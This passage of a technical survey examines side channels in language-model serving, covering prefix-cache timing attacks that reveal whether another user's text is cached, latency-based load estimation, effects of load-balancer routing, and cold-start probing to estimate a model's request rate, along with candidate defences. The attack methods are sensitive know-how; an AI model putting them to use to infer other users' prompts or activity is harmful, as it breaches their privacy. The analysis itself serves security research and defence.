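The H100 also has a larger default budget, 8,192 tokens per step instead of 2,048. Larger steps make short texts harder to detect, because skipping a few hundred tokens has less effect on which requests share a step. The attack Sun and Xiao built for 1,024-token texts on the L40S did not work at all on the H100. When there are several instances, the attack's success also depends on which one the load balancer sends the test to.

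### How often a positive answer is right

Even a small false-positive rate matters when few of the candidate texts are cached. In an analysis made after the experiments, Sun and Xiao found that, at up to half of capacity, the attack classified the text as cached in 732 of 733 trials when it was cached and in 1 of 782 when it was not. From the second figure, they calculated with 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is below 0.61%.

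Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 texts, of which 100 are cached. At a false-positive rate of 0.61%, the attacker gets about 60 false alarms and at least 99 correct detections, so a positive result is correct about 62% of the time. If only 10 of the texts are cached, there are about 61 false alarms and 10 correct detections, and a positive result is correct only 14% of the time. Both percentages are cautious lower bounds. If the true false-positive rate is the observed 1 in 782, they rise to about 89% and 44%.

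Real services usually have a gateway between the user and the engine. When Sun and Xiao added an encrypting proxy and moved the attacker to another machine, the advantage was still 0.88 to 0.98, but the false-positive rate rose to between 2.5% and 2.9%, for reasons they did not identify. At that rate, if one in 100 of the texts tested were cached, only about a quarter of positive answers would be right.

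Sun and Xiao did not measure any commercial service, so they do not know what budgets, batching or retention an attacker would face there. The attack also requires different users to share a cache, as they do on a vLLM server with default settings or behind a reseller's single account. Sun and Xiao report that they and others have observed such resellers in production.

The experiments tested only whether a given text was cached. They did not test whether unknown prompts could be reconstructed, although one used the method to tell which document another user's application had retrieved.

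### Output speed as a measure of total load

An outsider who wants to know how busy an instance is doesn't need to test for particular texts. The outsider's own answers arrive more slowly when other requests in the batch have long contexts, because the GPU has to read the stored KV cache of all running requests for every new token. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, a paper mainly about attacks that slow services down, describe the time for one decode step roughly as

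step time ≈ a × (KV cache in use ÷ memory bandwidth) + b,

where a depends on the model's architecture and the number format, and b covers work that doesn't depend on context length. When they recorded which GPU operations took longer under load, they found that attention took more time as more of the cache was in use, while other operations hardly changed. Chang and colleagues' measurements fit this roughly linear relationship, since a second long-context request slowed their test request by about as much as the first.

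Wang and colleagues then compared the gaps between tokens with the engine's record of cache use, using more than 900,000 pairs of measurements. A straight line explained 65% of the variation with one request running (R² = 0.649), 96% with four and 98% with sixteen. Cache use in this experiment never exceeded about 9%, so the close fit is weak evidence about a nearly full instance, where the engine may pause requests and make the gaps irregular. The fit also came mostly from differences between broad levels of cache use, and small changes within a level were harder to see.

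They next trained a classifier to sort cache use into ten levels from a sequence of gaps between tokens.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Laboratory server, 8-billion-parameter model | 87% |
| One production server, 235-billion-parameter model | 77% |
| Two production servers taking requests in turn | 68% |

The production tests make this result more realistic than laboratory tests alone would. In every test, a score that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones was close to the accuracy, so the classifier was not just predicting the most common level. For the last test, Wang and colleagues reused the classifier from the single production server without retraining it. Cache use in that test never went above 63%, so it covered no very high levels.

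Long gaps between pieces of an answer were a simpler but less consistent signal of load. On the two production servers, no gap exceeded 66 milliseconds at low load, while the longest at high load was 1.3 seconds. But gaps above 200 milliseconds were more common at medium load (2,954 in 3.5 million) than at high load (828 in 4.0 million), so an observer who counted only these gaps would have ranked the two loads in the wrong order.

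An outsider would also have to calibrate the measurement. Wang and colleagues trained each classifier on data that included the true cache use, and they recommend training on the same model and type of hardware as the target, but a customer of a commercial service may not know what hardware the service uses. The method also requires an answer that arrives nearly token by token, and Sun and Xiao note that some servers combine several tokens before sending them.

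### From total load to the mix of requests

Very different workloads can use the same amount of cache. By the averages in the production traces described earlier, one call from a TraceLab coding agent uses about as much cache as 67 open-ended chat calls, if none of them share text. Total cache use alone doesn't show whether the load comes from one programmer or several dozen people chatting. Similarly, a delay in the queue could come from one long prompt or several short ones.

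Combining signals might narrow the possibilities. The attack on the cache can also be used to estimate how many of the attacker's tokens fit into each step. The rest of the step's token budget goes to other users, and each request in decode takes one token, so subtracting the attacker's tokens from the budget gives a rough count of the other users' requests in decode. Dividing total cache use by that count would give an average context length, which could distinguish a service full of coding agents from one full of short chats.

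Neither Sun and Xiao nor Wang and colleagues tried this, and the count would probably be imprecise. At half of capacity, 39 to 53 requests were typically running at once, which is only 2% to 3% of a 2,048-token budget. Even an accurate average would not show whether the requests were all medium-length or a mix of very long and very short ones.

Checking whether an application's standing instructions are cached could add some detail, but a hit doesn't show how much of the load comes from that application, because one request leaves the same cached text as a thousand.

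## Load balancing across several servers

A popular model runs on many instances, each usually with its own queue and cache. A co-tenant who times a queue or tests a cache can therefore learn about another user's request only if the load balancer sends both users' requests to the same instance. How often that happens depends on the load balancer's rule.

### How a load balancer chooses

Round robin sends requests to the instances in rotation, regardless of how busy each one is. This works badly for language models, because some requests need far more work than others and nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao et al., 2025) found that under round robin one instance could use up to 2.64 times as much cache memory as another.

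With power-of-two choices, the load balancer picks two instances at random and uses the less busy one. *The Power of Two Choices in Randomized Load Balancing* (Mitzenmacher) analyses the general version, where each arriving customer joins the shortest of d randomly chosen queues. *DLB* (Balseiro, Wydrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's load balancer for AI models, which uses a version of this rule that compares the number of tokens waiting at each server.

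Neither rule takes into account the sender or content of a request, so both spread a conversation's requests over many caches. Session stickiness avoids this by sending every request with the same session or user identifier to the same instance. vLLM's load balancer, for example, can compute a hash of the identifier (a number that is always the same for the same input) and use it to pick the instance.

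Cache-affinity routing chooses an instance based on the text of the prompt. In SkyLB, later renamed SkyWalker, the load balancer records which prompt prefixes it has sent to each instance. It then sends each new prompt to the available instance with the longest matching prefix.

Affinity matters more as a service grows. In *CacheRoute*, a paper from Meta, Cheng (2026) considers a business that sends λ requests per minute to a service with R instances. If the load balancer spreads the requests evenly, each instance receives one from that business every R/λ minutes. With one request per minute and 30 instances, the gap is half an hour, and the cache may have dropped the business's text by then. Adding instances makes the gap longer. Sending each business to a fixed instance keeps its text in the cache, but a few busy businesses can then overload one instance.

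CacheRoute tries to avoid both problems by planning ahead. It measures how many requests each business sends, then assigns businesses, busiest first, to the instance with the least expected load. The quietest businesses get no fixed instance, and their requests are routed by power-of-two choices. Cheng compared several rules on a 70-billion-parameter model running as 30 instances on 60 GPUs, using artificial traffic with the statistics of a chatbot service for businesses.

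| Rule | Share of prompt tokens from the cache | Time to first token, slowest 1%, at 100 requests per second | Requests per second with that time under 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-of-two choices | 64.1% | 5.7 s | 42 |
| Stickiness by hashing | 87.3% | 8.5 s | 30 |
| CacheRoute | 93.2% | 1.8 s | 176 |

Sticky routing recovered most of the cached work but had the longest delays, because some instances built up long queues. Affinity doesn't always help. On one workload with a 32-billion-parameter model, CacheRoute raised the cached share only from 1.1% to 11.8%, and the service could handle only half to two thirds as many requests as with power-of-two choices.

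At Google, 60% to 70% of requests can benefit from prefix caching, and reuse cuts prefill work by 40% to 50%, according to Balseiro and colleagues. DLB returns a session to the same cell (a group of servers in one place) as long as the expected delay there, minus the time the cache should save, is lower than the expected delay at the best alternative. Suppose the usual cell would take 3 seconds, the cache would save 1 second, and another cell would take 2.5 seconds. The session stays, because 3 − 1 = 2 is less than 2.5. If the usual cell's delay rises to 4 seconds, the session moves, and its later requests go to the new cell.

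### What it means to share an instance

If cache-affinity routing sends two requests to the same instance, that suggests they begin with the same text. Round robin and power-of-two choices ignore the text, so a shared instance reveals nothing about it. Cache-affinity routing also sends an attacker's guess directly to the instance that holds the victim's cached copy, however many other instances there are.

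Which machine receives a request can depend on details of an agent's design. OpenAI chooses a machine based partly on its current load and partly on a hash of the prompt's first tokens, which include any tool definitions. Requests from two agents with the same tools therefore tend to go to the same machine, though OpenAI describes this routing only within one organisation and region. DLB's routing is sticky by session, so two unrelated users who send the same text to Google reach the same machine only by chance.

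Affinity could make load measurements more specific. An attacker who knows how an application's prompts begin could send requests with the same opening, reach the instance that serves the application, and measure how busy that instance is. If few other applications used the instance, the attacker would learn more about that application than by measuring a random instance. Giving each account its own cache would not prevent this if the load balancer still compared prompts across accounts.

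The number of instances that hold a text could also show roughly how often people send it, which a hit on a single instance can't. OpenAI says that traffic above 15 requests per minute can overflow to other machines, and CacheRoute gives very busy customers several instances. For example, if one instance can take 5 requests per second from a customer, a customer who sends 12 gets three. An attacker who found the text on all three would learn that it was in heavy use. This would work only for unusually busy texts, since no business in Cheng's main workload needed a second instance. Both ideas are inferences from the routing rules, because the experiments with several instances tested only whether a text was cached.

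### Experiments with two and four instances

Sun and Xiao ran those experiments on two and four vLLM instances, each with its own cache and its own L40S GPU. They used the load balancer from vLLM's production stack, first with cache-affinity routing (described in vLLM's *Prefix Aware Routing*) and then with round robin. Under affinity, the attacker first sent openings that nobody else used, to learn which of its own requests shared an instance, and then ran one test on each instance. As on a single instance, the test was a burst of short requests around the guessed text, and the attacker could tell from their finishing times whether the engine had skipped any work.

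The figures below are one-shot advantages with each instance at a quarter or half of its capacity.

| Routing | Text length (tokens) | Quarter of capacity | Half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two instances, affinity | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Two instances, affinity | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Four instances, affinity | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four instances, affinity | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Two instances, round robin, one test | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
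| Four instances, round robin, one test | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Two instances, round robin, a test on each | 1,024 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Two instances, round robin, a test on each | 4,096 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Four instances, round robin, a test on each | 1,024 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Four instances, round robin, a test on each | 4,096 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

With affinity, the attack on the longer text (4,096 tokens) worked almost as well on four instances as on one, but the shorter text (1,024 tokens) became clearly harder to detect. This is probably because other users' requests disturb the test more often. All requests enter through the same load balancer, which receives four times as many when four instances each carry the same load as the single one. If requests arrive at random and a test on one instance has an 80% chance of running undisturbed, the chance with four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The test for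 the shorter text also lasts longer because it needs 51 requests during its sensitive period, compared with 19 for the longer text.

Sample sizes were small. Under affinity, each figure came from 42 to 55 trials with the text cached and about as many without, so the apparent improvement from 0.90 to 0.98 at the higher load may well be due to chance. For four instances, the lowest 90% confidence interval extended down to 0.47.

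The number of tokens per engine step mattered here too. On two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, where vLLM's default budget is 8,192 tokens per step, the advantage under affinity was 0.75 to 0.93 for texts of 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, but only 0.14 to 0.45 for texts of 1,024 tokens.

### Why random routing dilutes the attack

Suppose the load balancer chooses among N instances at random, and only one of them holds the victim's text. A single test reaches that instance with probability 1/N. Let t be the probability that the attacker answers "cached" when the test does reach the text, and f the probability of a false alarm when it doesn't. The attacker's advantage is then

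(1/N) × t + (1 − 1/N) × f − f = (t − f)/N,

which is the advantage on a single instance divided by N.

With two instances, the measured advantage was 0.45, close to half of 0.87 or 0.88 (about 0.44). With four instances, the measured values were lower than the 0.15 to 0.18 expected from taking a quarter of 0.60 to 0.71. Round robin rotates through the instances rather than picking one at random, and in this experiment it put the test on the victim's instance in only 13% of trials instead of the expected 25%.

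Repeating the test recovers much of the loss. Each random test misses the right instance with probability 1 − 1/N, so the chance that at least one of i tests reaches it is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^i.

With four instances and four tests, the formula gives 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68. It ignores the copy that each test leaves on its instance. If a later test lands on the same instance, the attacker may mistake that copy for the victim's. Four random tests all land on different instances only about 9% of the time (24 in 256). Sending one test to each instance avoids this problem, and in Sun and Xiao's experiments it raised the advantage for the 1,024-token text on four instances from at most 0.11 to between 0.34 and 0.41. That is still below the result under affinity, perhaps because each additional test is another chance for a disturbance or a false alarm.

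Random routing reduces cache hits for honest users by the same share as for an attacker. If a second user's prompt begins with the same 4,096 tokens, affinity saves the engine all 4,096 tokens of prefill, while random routing over four instances saves an average of 1,024. After 20 random requests with the same opening, the chance that a given instance holds it is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or more than 99%, so both the next user and an attacker with a single test will almost certainly get a cache hit. Random routing therefore protects rare texts much better than popular ones.

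The audit by Gu and colleagues may include a real example. In the embedding models at OpenAI and Azure, caching showed up only after 25 requests. With 25 servers, the formula would give a 4% chance of a cache hit after one request and 64% after 25, but the actual number of servers is unknown.

Random routing also reduces cache reuse that involves no sharing between strangers. Most of what a coding agent reads from the cache is presumably its own earlier context. If its calls were routed at random among four instances, only a quarter would reach the instance with the latest context. Cheng's comparison suggests that the loss can be large. The service there handled about four times as many requests with CacheRoute as with power-of-two choices, and most of the additional reuse came from each business's own instructions. As a defence, random routing would sacrifice little performance only where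 affinity gains little anyway, as in the 32-billion-parameter example.

### Shared stores, large fleets and changing assignments

Dilution depends on each instance having its own cache. Some operators connect their instances to a shared store so that any instance can reuse the same work. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) reports that such a store let a request on one instance reuse text cached by another, even when the two requests had different salts, which should have prevented this. It happened with models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. A saturated store hid the timing difference, while a faster connection made it clearer. With a shared store, a test could succeed on any instance, so the factor of 1/N would disappear. Sun and Xiao have not measured their attack with a shared store.

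The experiments have not covered large fleets either. The largest used four instances, whereas Google's load balancer covers hundreds of cells and millions of accelerators. With 100 instances and random routing, each test would have a 1% chance of reaching the right cache, so the attacker would need 229 tests for a 90% chance of reaching it at least once. At 17,000 to 22,000 input tokens per test, the attacker would have to send about four or five million tokens before the victim's text leaves the cache. Affinity would greatly reduce this difficulty, but the whole burst would still have to arrive in order on one instance.

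The attack may be difficult in a large service. DLB runs between 5 and 200 router processes in each cell and distributes requests among them in rotation, so the parts of a burst can take different paths. Sun and Xiao saw this problem on a small scale with two API servers in front of one engine. Some of the attacker's requests arrived out of order, and the advantage for a 1,024-token text fell to 0.38. Leaving 30 milliseconds between the groups of requests restored it to 0.93.

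Using several regions would complicate the attack further. SkyLB uses instances in the user's own region while any are available and forwards requests to other regions only when all of them are full, so an attacker would usually need to be in the victim's region. Xia and colleagues also found that the shared opening of two prompts from different regions averaged only 2.5% of the shorter prompt's length, which leaves little overlap to exploit. But forwarding can add up to 200 milliseconds of network delay, and a co-tenant could infer from a sudden jump of that size that its own region was full, though nobody appears to have measured this.

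The assignments can also change during an attack. When Cheng recalculated CacheRoute's plan from scratch after small changes in demand, 94.5% of the assignments changed, and the cached share temporarily fell by 13.6 percentage points while the newly assigned instances filled their caches. Just after such a change, an attacker's test could go to the new instance while the victim's text was still cached on the old one, and the attacker would wrongly conclude that nobody had sent that text. The attacker might detect the change from a drop in hits on their own texts, but the drop wouldn't reveal why the plan had changed. Sun and Xiao kept the number of instances fixed in each experiment, so their results don't show how well the attack works when a service adds or removes instances.

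## Autoscaling events and cold starts

A commercial service adds or removes model instances as demand changes, which affects how long customers wait. The effect is largest when no instance is running, because a cold start often takes about a minute, while a ready model usually begins its answer in under a second.

### How an autoscaler decides

An autoscaler repeatedly compares a measurement, such as processor use, with a target. *Kubernetes Autoscaling* (Ben David and Bremler-Barr, 2021) describes how Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications on many machines, does this. Kubernetes averages processor use over the last minute and does nothing while the average stays within 10% of the target. Outside that range, it chooses the number of copies of an application that should bring the average back to the target. For example, if the target is 50% and four copies are running at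 100%, the total is 400%, so Kubernetes runs 400/50 = 8 copies.

If the existing machines have no room for the new copies, another controller, which checks every 10 seconds, orders more machines. In Ben David and Bremler-Barr's tests on Google Cloud, a new machine took about two minutes to become ready. Kubernetes removes capacity more slowly. By default, it waits through five minutes of low load before it removes a copy, and in the tests it removed idle machines only after another ten minutes. This cool-down keeps the service from stopping machines it will soon need again.

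Request counts are a poor measure of a language model's load, so *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) argues that its autoscaler should also track progress in tokens.

Serverless platforms charge customers only while their models are in use, and they can scale a model to zero instances. *Tangram* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a controller handles each request by first checking whether any instance has the model loaded. If none does, the controller starts an instance on a free GPU, or the request waits until a GPU is free. After its last answer, the instance stays ready for a keep-alive period, for example four minutes, then shuts down and releases its GPU memory.

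### How long a cold start takes

*InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the start-up time of several popular models with the time to first token of a ready model. For a request of length 1,000, a ready model produced its first token in 0.08 to 0.81 seconds. Starting a model took about 50 to 300 seconds, so the cold start made up 99.6% to 99.9% of the total delay.

Other measurements differ because they count different steps. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) started models on a server that had never run them. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) timed only the vLLM engine's startup, with the model's files already in the server's memory, so its times exclude starting a container and fetching files over a network.

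| Measurement | Model size (parameters) | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan, He and colleagues | Under 10 billion | About 50 s |
| Yuan, He and colleagues | About 70 billion | About 160 s |
| Yuan, He and colleagues | Over 400 billion | About 300 s |
| Kim and colleagues, ordinary start | 1–14 billion | 57–85 s |
| Kim and colleagues, with shared and prepared work | 1–14 billion | 11–21 s |
| Kabakibo and colleagues, engine only | 3 billion | 20 s |

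Loading the model's weights can be a small part of a cold start. In Kim and colleagues' test of a 7-billion-parameter model, the cold start took 74.3 seconds, of which loading the weights took 6.9. Compiling the model took 24.4 seconds, setting up the engine 17.2, and working out how much memory to give the KV cache 12.6. Most of this work gives the same result on every server or doesn't depend on the model. Their system, CAIRN, therefore does the model-specific work once, stores the results in memory that all the servers share, and completes the general set-up before a request arrives.

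Even an 11-second cold start is more than ten times as long as the slowest response that Yuan, He and colleagues measured from a model that was ready. An outsider can detect a cold start with a stopwatch, whereas a cache hit often changes the delay by only a fraction of a second. Queues are the main source of confusion. If every GPU is busy, a request may wait a minute before the model begins to load, which looks like a longer cold start from outside.

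The length of a cold start could also indicate the model's size. On a platform the outsider knows well, a start of five minutes would suggest a much larger model than a start of one minute. But start-up time also depends on the software version. Kabakibo and colleagues found that start-up times for the same model on the same type of GPU varied more than fourfold across nine major releases of vLLM.

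### Estimating how often others use a model

A cold start usually means that nobody has used the model recently, so an outsider can estimate a model's request rate by checking how often it is cold. Suppose the platform keeps an instance for a time T after its last request, and other people's requests arrive independently at an average rate r. The probability that no request arrives during a period of length T is

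e^(−rT).

*HotSwap* (Li, Tiwari and Cooperman, 2024) uses this formula to predict how often serverless functions (small programs that a cloud runs on demand) start cold. An outsider can use it in reverse, to estimate the rate r of other users' requests from how often the model is cold. The outsider sends a probe, waits longer than T so that the probe no longer keeps the instance alive, and sends another. Each probe finds the model cold if nobody else has used it during the last T minutes, which happens with probability e^(−rT).

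If T is 10 minutes and 14 of 40 probes are cold, the cold share is 0.35. Then

r = −ln(0.35)/10 ≈ 0.105 per minute,

or about 6 requests an hour. With only 40 probes, chance alone leaves a wide range, from roughly 4 to 9 an hour at 95% confidence. The probes must be more than 10 minutes apart, so the whole measurement takes nearly seven hours, and the result is an average over that time.

The method works only for models that people use now and then. At one request a minute, about one probe in 22,000 would be cold. At one request a day, 99.3% of probes would be cold, and all 40 probes would be cold about three times out of four, which would show only that the model is rarely used. Kim and colleagues write that most models on serverless platforms receive requests rarely or in bursts with long idle periods, so many may be used too rarely for a precise estimate. More than half of the functions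 in the Azure serverless records that Li and colleagues used ran less than about 1.4 times a day.

Counting how often a model starts is less informative than probing it. By Li and colleagues' formula, a model that receives r requests a minute and has a keep-alive period of T minutes starts r × e^(−rT) times a minute on average. This number is low both for a rarely used model, which gets few requests, and for a busy one, which seldom shuts down. With a keep-alive period of 15 minutes, ten starts a day could come from about 11 requests a day or from about 340. Someone who saw only the starts, for instance in an infrastructure bill, couldn't tell which.

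An eavesdropper on the network can detect a likely cold start without sending probes. If a user's encrypted request goes unanswered for a minute and later ones get a response in half a second, the eavesdropper can infer that the model had probably been idle, with no one else using it. On a company's private deployment, this could show when the working day begins.

### When the estimate goes wrong

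The estimated request rate depends on T, which the platform may not disclose. According to Li and colleagues, Azure and AWS adjust it between 5 and 30 minutes for serverless functions. A cold share of 35% would mean about 13 requests an hour if T were 5 minutes, but only about 2 if it were 30. An outsider could estimate T by uploading their own model and finding the longest gap between requests after which it still answers promptly, but the result would hold for other models only if the platform used the same T for all of them.

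On some platforms, T also depends on demand for other models. *λScale* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated servers that could each hold three models in main memory. Twelve models were in use, and each received one request a minute. When a server needed space, it removed the model that had gone unused the longest. More than 95% of models stayed in memory for less than 15 seconds. Slow starts measured by an outsider on such a platform would reflect competition from the other eleven models as much as use of the one being tested.

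The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, but a coding agent usually makes several model calls for each user request. If these calls come within a few minutes, they keep the instance alive for only slightly longer than a single call would. The estimate therefore measures bursts of activity, and an estimate of six an hour could mean six chat questions or six agent tasks with dozens of calls each. A smaller error arises because the keep-alive period starts only when an answer ends. If starting the model and answering take a minute, the instance remains available for about 11 minutes instead of 10, and the outsider overestimates the rate by about 10%.

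A popular model with a pool of instances nearly always has at least one running, so probes almost never find it cold. When they do, the cause may be something other than inactivity, and Yuan, He and colleagues list several possibilities, including a burst that exceeds the capacity of the running instances, an update to the model's weights or settings, and recovery from a crash. Li and colleagues report that more than 99% of cold starts for ordinary functions on production serverless platforms happened because no instance was active, but the share may be lower for language models.

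Platforms can also load software before a request arrives. *New Kids* (2026), a study of serverless platforms, describes how AWS uses machine learning to predict requests and prepare instances. AWS says this keeps cold starts below 1% of calls in production. If a platform did this for language models, a fast response might show only that the platform had predicted a request. Regular probes could even lead it to predict the next probe.

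In some newer systems, a start can be neither fully cold nor fully warm. Zhu, Shen and colleagues' Tangram leaves a model's weights in unused GPU memory after its instance shuts down, which cut the time to first token during a cold start by 23% to 55% compared with earlier methods. An outsider might then see three typical delays, depending on whether the model is running, has stopped but still has its weights in GPU memory, or has stopped and lost them. The third delay would suggest that other models had needed the memory, so speeding up cold starts this way could reveal something new about the system's load.

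### What a scale-out event shows

When a burst exceeds a service's capacity, customers see delays rise, stay high while new instances start, and then fall. If the autoscaler measures load for one minute and the model takes 160 seconds to start, the slow period lasts at least 3 minutes and 40 seconds. An outsider who sent the same short request every few seconds could record this pattern and conclude that demand had stayed above the autoscaler's threshold for about a minute or more.

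Yu and colleagues show 12-hour records from Alibaba Cloud and Azure's OpenAI service in which the request rate rises more than tenfold within a few minutes. But an outsider who sees only autoscaling events can't see every burst. The autoscaler may not react to a burst of 20 seconds, and with a five-minute cool-down, bursts that come every four minutes look like a single long busy period.

The number of new instances would give a rough idea of how much the load grew. If a service goes from four instances to eight, its measured load has probably about doubled. With cache-affinity routing, an outsider might be able to count the instances by finding out which of their own requests share one, as Sun and Xiao did before their tests.

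Even an exact count wouldn't explain the increase. The load could double because twice as many people are using the service, the same people are sending longer prompts, or one large customer has started a batch job. A fall in cache hits would have a similar effect, since the instances would process more text for the same requests. A scale-out at exactly midnight every night suggests a scheduled job, but it doesn't show what the job does.

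Scaling to zero might reveal more about an agent's workflow if the agent uses several models. Suppose an outsider repeatedly probes two rarely used models at the same moments and finds each of them warm half the time. If their uses were unrelated, both would be warm in about 25% of the tests. If both were warm in 45%, their uses would appear related, and an agent that calls one after the other is a plausible explanation. Two groups of customers who work the same office hours would produce the same pattern, so the outsider would have to compare results from the same time of day. The probes also wouldn't show which model was called first if both calls came within one keep-alive period.

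No one appears to have published an experiment on inferring an AI service's request mix or an agent's workflow from scaling events. The rate estimate also seems untested on an AI service. A convincing test would run several known workloads that each put the same total load on a service, such as many short chats in one run and a few coding agents in another, and check whether an outsider could distinguish them using only the scaling events.

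### Experiments on ordinary cloud services

The closest experiments concern attacks that try to waste a victim's money. *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms* (Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides, 2017) analyses the Yo-Yo attack, in which the attacker sends a burst of traffic until the victim's service adds machines, pauses until the service removes them, then repeats. Users suffer during each scale-up, and the victim pays for idle machines after each burst.

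The attacker needs to know when the service has finished scaling. *DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism* (Cohen Gadol, 2016), a thesis on the same attack, shows how to tell from response times. The test service was a simple web server on Amazon's cloud that normally received 10 requests a second, and the attack added 40. While the service was adding machines, the attacker's test requests took more than a second. When they got faster, the attacker knew the extra machines were working.

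It was harder to tell when the service had removed the machines, because response times are short whenever traffic is light. Cohen Gadol sent a small burst, too brief to trigger scaling, and timed a few requests during it. If the response times stayed below 1,000 milliseconds, the extra machines were still there. This works best when the service removes all the extra machines at once. If it removes them gradually, the attacker must first learn how slow the service is without any of them.

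Response times didn't reveal the autoscaler's exact settings. If the service adds all its machines at once, an attacker can measure how long it takes after a burst starts for responses to speed up, but that delay includes both the autoscaler's waiting period and the machines' start-up time. Cohen Gadol suggests separating the two by trying bursts at different intervals, but leaves this to future work.

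In their later study of Kubernetes, Ben David and Bremler-Barr assume that the attacker knows the default delays; they don't infer the service's state from outside. They used 10-minute bursts at 20 times the normal traffic, with 20-minute pauses between them, and the service grew from 4 machines to 32. The study therefore shows that autoscalers are predictable, but it isn't evidence that response times reveal their state.

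In both studies the attacker caused the scaling and so knew why it happened. Cohen Gadol's method of detecting extra machines should also work when ordinary customers cause the scaling, since it measures spare capacity directly. On a language model service, the attacker would have to use the same prompt length each time and avoid cached text, or the delays would vary for other reasons.

Scaling can also help an attacker get onto a victim's machine. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, studied Google Cloud Run, a serverless platform for ordinary programs. When demand for a program rose sharply, Cloud Run spread its new instances over many physical machines, and the researchers used this to place their own instances widely. To see which instances shared a machine, they read a hardware counter that restarts at zero when the machine boots. Dividing the counter by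 its frequency gives the time since the last boot, which usually differs between machines.

In each of three US data centres, the researchers' instances always shared a machine with at least one of the victim's, and they shared machines with 61% to 100% of the victim's instances overall. In the largest data centre, the researchers had observed at least 1,702 machines and occupied 904 of them at once, at an estimated cost of 23 US dollars. The researchers reported the problem to Google in August 2023.

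The researchers got as far as sharing a machine with their victims but did not extract information from them, though Ristenpart and colleagues had shown that a neighbour's processor cache can reveal its web traffic. According to Zhu, Shen and colleagues, a language model instance normally has its GPU memory to itself, so a neighbour might share only the machine's processor, main memory and network connection. However, Kabakibo and colleagues found that the first four of vLLM's six start-up steps depend mainly on the processor. A neighbour might therefore notice a model starting because its own programs slowed down, but nobody seems to have tested this.

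### Warm pools, minimum instances and random shutdown times

The most direct way to hide whether others have used a model is to always keep at least one instance running. The model is then never cold for lack of use, so the rate estimate fails. *New Kids* notes that AWS Lambda lets customers keep a minimum number of instances warm and bills for the whole time they run.

The less often people use a model, the more extra GPU time it takes to keep an instance on permanently. Ignoring the time spent starting and answering, an instance with keep-alive period T runs for a fraction 1 − e^(−rT) of the day. In the example with 35% cold probes, it already runs 65% of the time, so keeping it on permanently requires about 54% more GPU time. A model with one request a day and a 10-minute keep-alive period would need about 144 times as much GPU time, which makes the defence impractical for a large catalogue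 of rarely used models.

Keeping at least one instance running doesn't hide scale-out events. To avoid them, an operator would always need enough instances for the highest load. Kabakibo and colleagues found that peak request rates in several production records were 2 to 20 times the average. If all requests needed the same amount of work, a service built for those peaks would use 5% to 50% of its capacity on average.

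A longer keep-alive period (T) is cheaper, but it mainly changes which models an outsider can measure. For a model with about 6 requests an hour, extending T from 10 to 30 minutes reduces the share of cold probes from 35% to about 4% and makes the estimate much less precise. For a model with one request an hour, the same change reduces the share from 85% to 61% and makes the estimate more precise.

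Warm pools shorten cold starts but don't eliminate them. The platform prepares processes that have finished the general set-up but haven't loaded a model, so any model can use them. In a one-hour test based on Azure's records, CAIRN, which combines a warm pool with shared start-up work, reduced the median time to first token from 32.5 to 11.8 seconds, still far longer than a ready model needs.

A warm pool can also create a new signal when it runs out. Kim and colleagues tested a version with one prepared process per server, which took 13.9 seconds to replace. When a request for a different model arrived just after the first had finished, the replacement wasn't ready and the cold start took 33.1 seconds. Starting the replacement earlier made it ready in time, but the extra work competed for the processor and lengthened cold starts from about 15 seconds to about 18. A customer who knew these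 figures could infer from an unusually slow start that another model had just started on the same server. CAIRN avoids most of the delay by copying its replacements from a process that has already completed set-up.

An operator could also choose the keep-alive time at random after each request. This makes it harder to work out when the last request came, but averages still leak. Suppose T is 5 or 15 minutes with equal probability, and the request rate is 0.105 a minute. The share of cold probes is then

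(e^(−0.525) + e^(−1.575))/2 ≈ 0.40.

An outsider who knows the two values can solve this equation for the rate as before. Ordinary users get slightly more cold starts, on 40% of requests instead of the 35% with a fixed 10 minutes. The defence would work better if the operator kept the distribution secret and gave each model a different one, so that outsiders couldn't learn it from a model of their own.

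No study appears to have tested random keep-alive times as a privacy measure. The closest work, *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability* (Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), randomised whether Kubernetes scaled at all, to defend against attacks that run up a victim's bill. Under normal traffic, charges billed by the minute fell to 90.4% of those with standard scaling, and the service dropped a negligible number of requests. Some randomness in scaling may therefore do little harm to an operator's budget or service, but the tests used an online shop, and a language model takes much longer to start.

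## Choice of model as a record of the request's topic

A model router's choices are easier to observe than a load balancer's, because the name of the model that answers is usually recorded in a log and on a bill. An outsider has to infer a load balancer's choices from timing.

### How a model router chooses

Cost-quality routers are designed to use a strong, expensive model only where it will give a better answer than a weaker one. RouteLLM, an open-source router trained on human votes between pairs of answers, estimates from a request's text how likely people are to prefer the strong model's answer. Requests with an estimate above a threshold go to the strong model, and the operator sets the threshold to fit a budget, such as sending half of all requests there. Another open router, notdiamond-0001, chooses between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a similar way.

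Some routers use simpler rules. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing* describes a scorer that checks seven features of a request and assigns it to one of four tiers, each with its own model. Words such as "function" or "database" have the most weight, followed by technical terms and phrases such as "step by step". In the documentation's example, a seven-token question containing "what is" scores −0.15 and goes to the cheapest tier. The top tier starts at 0.60. Operators can also add keyword rules, such as one that sends every request mentioning Kubernetes to the top tier.

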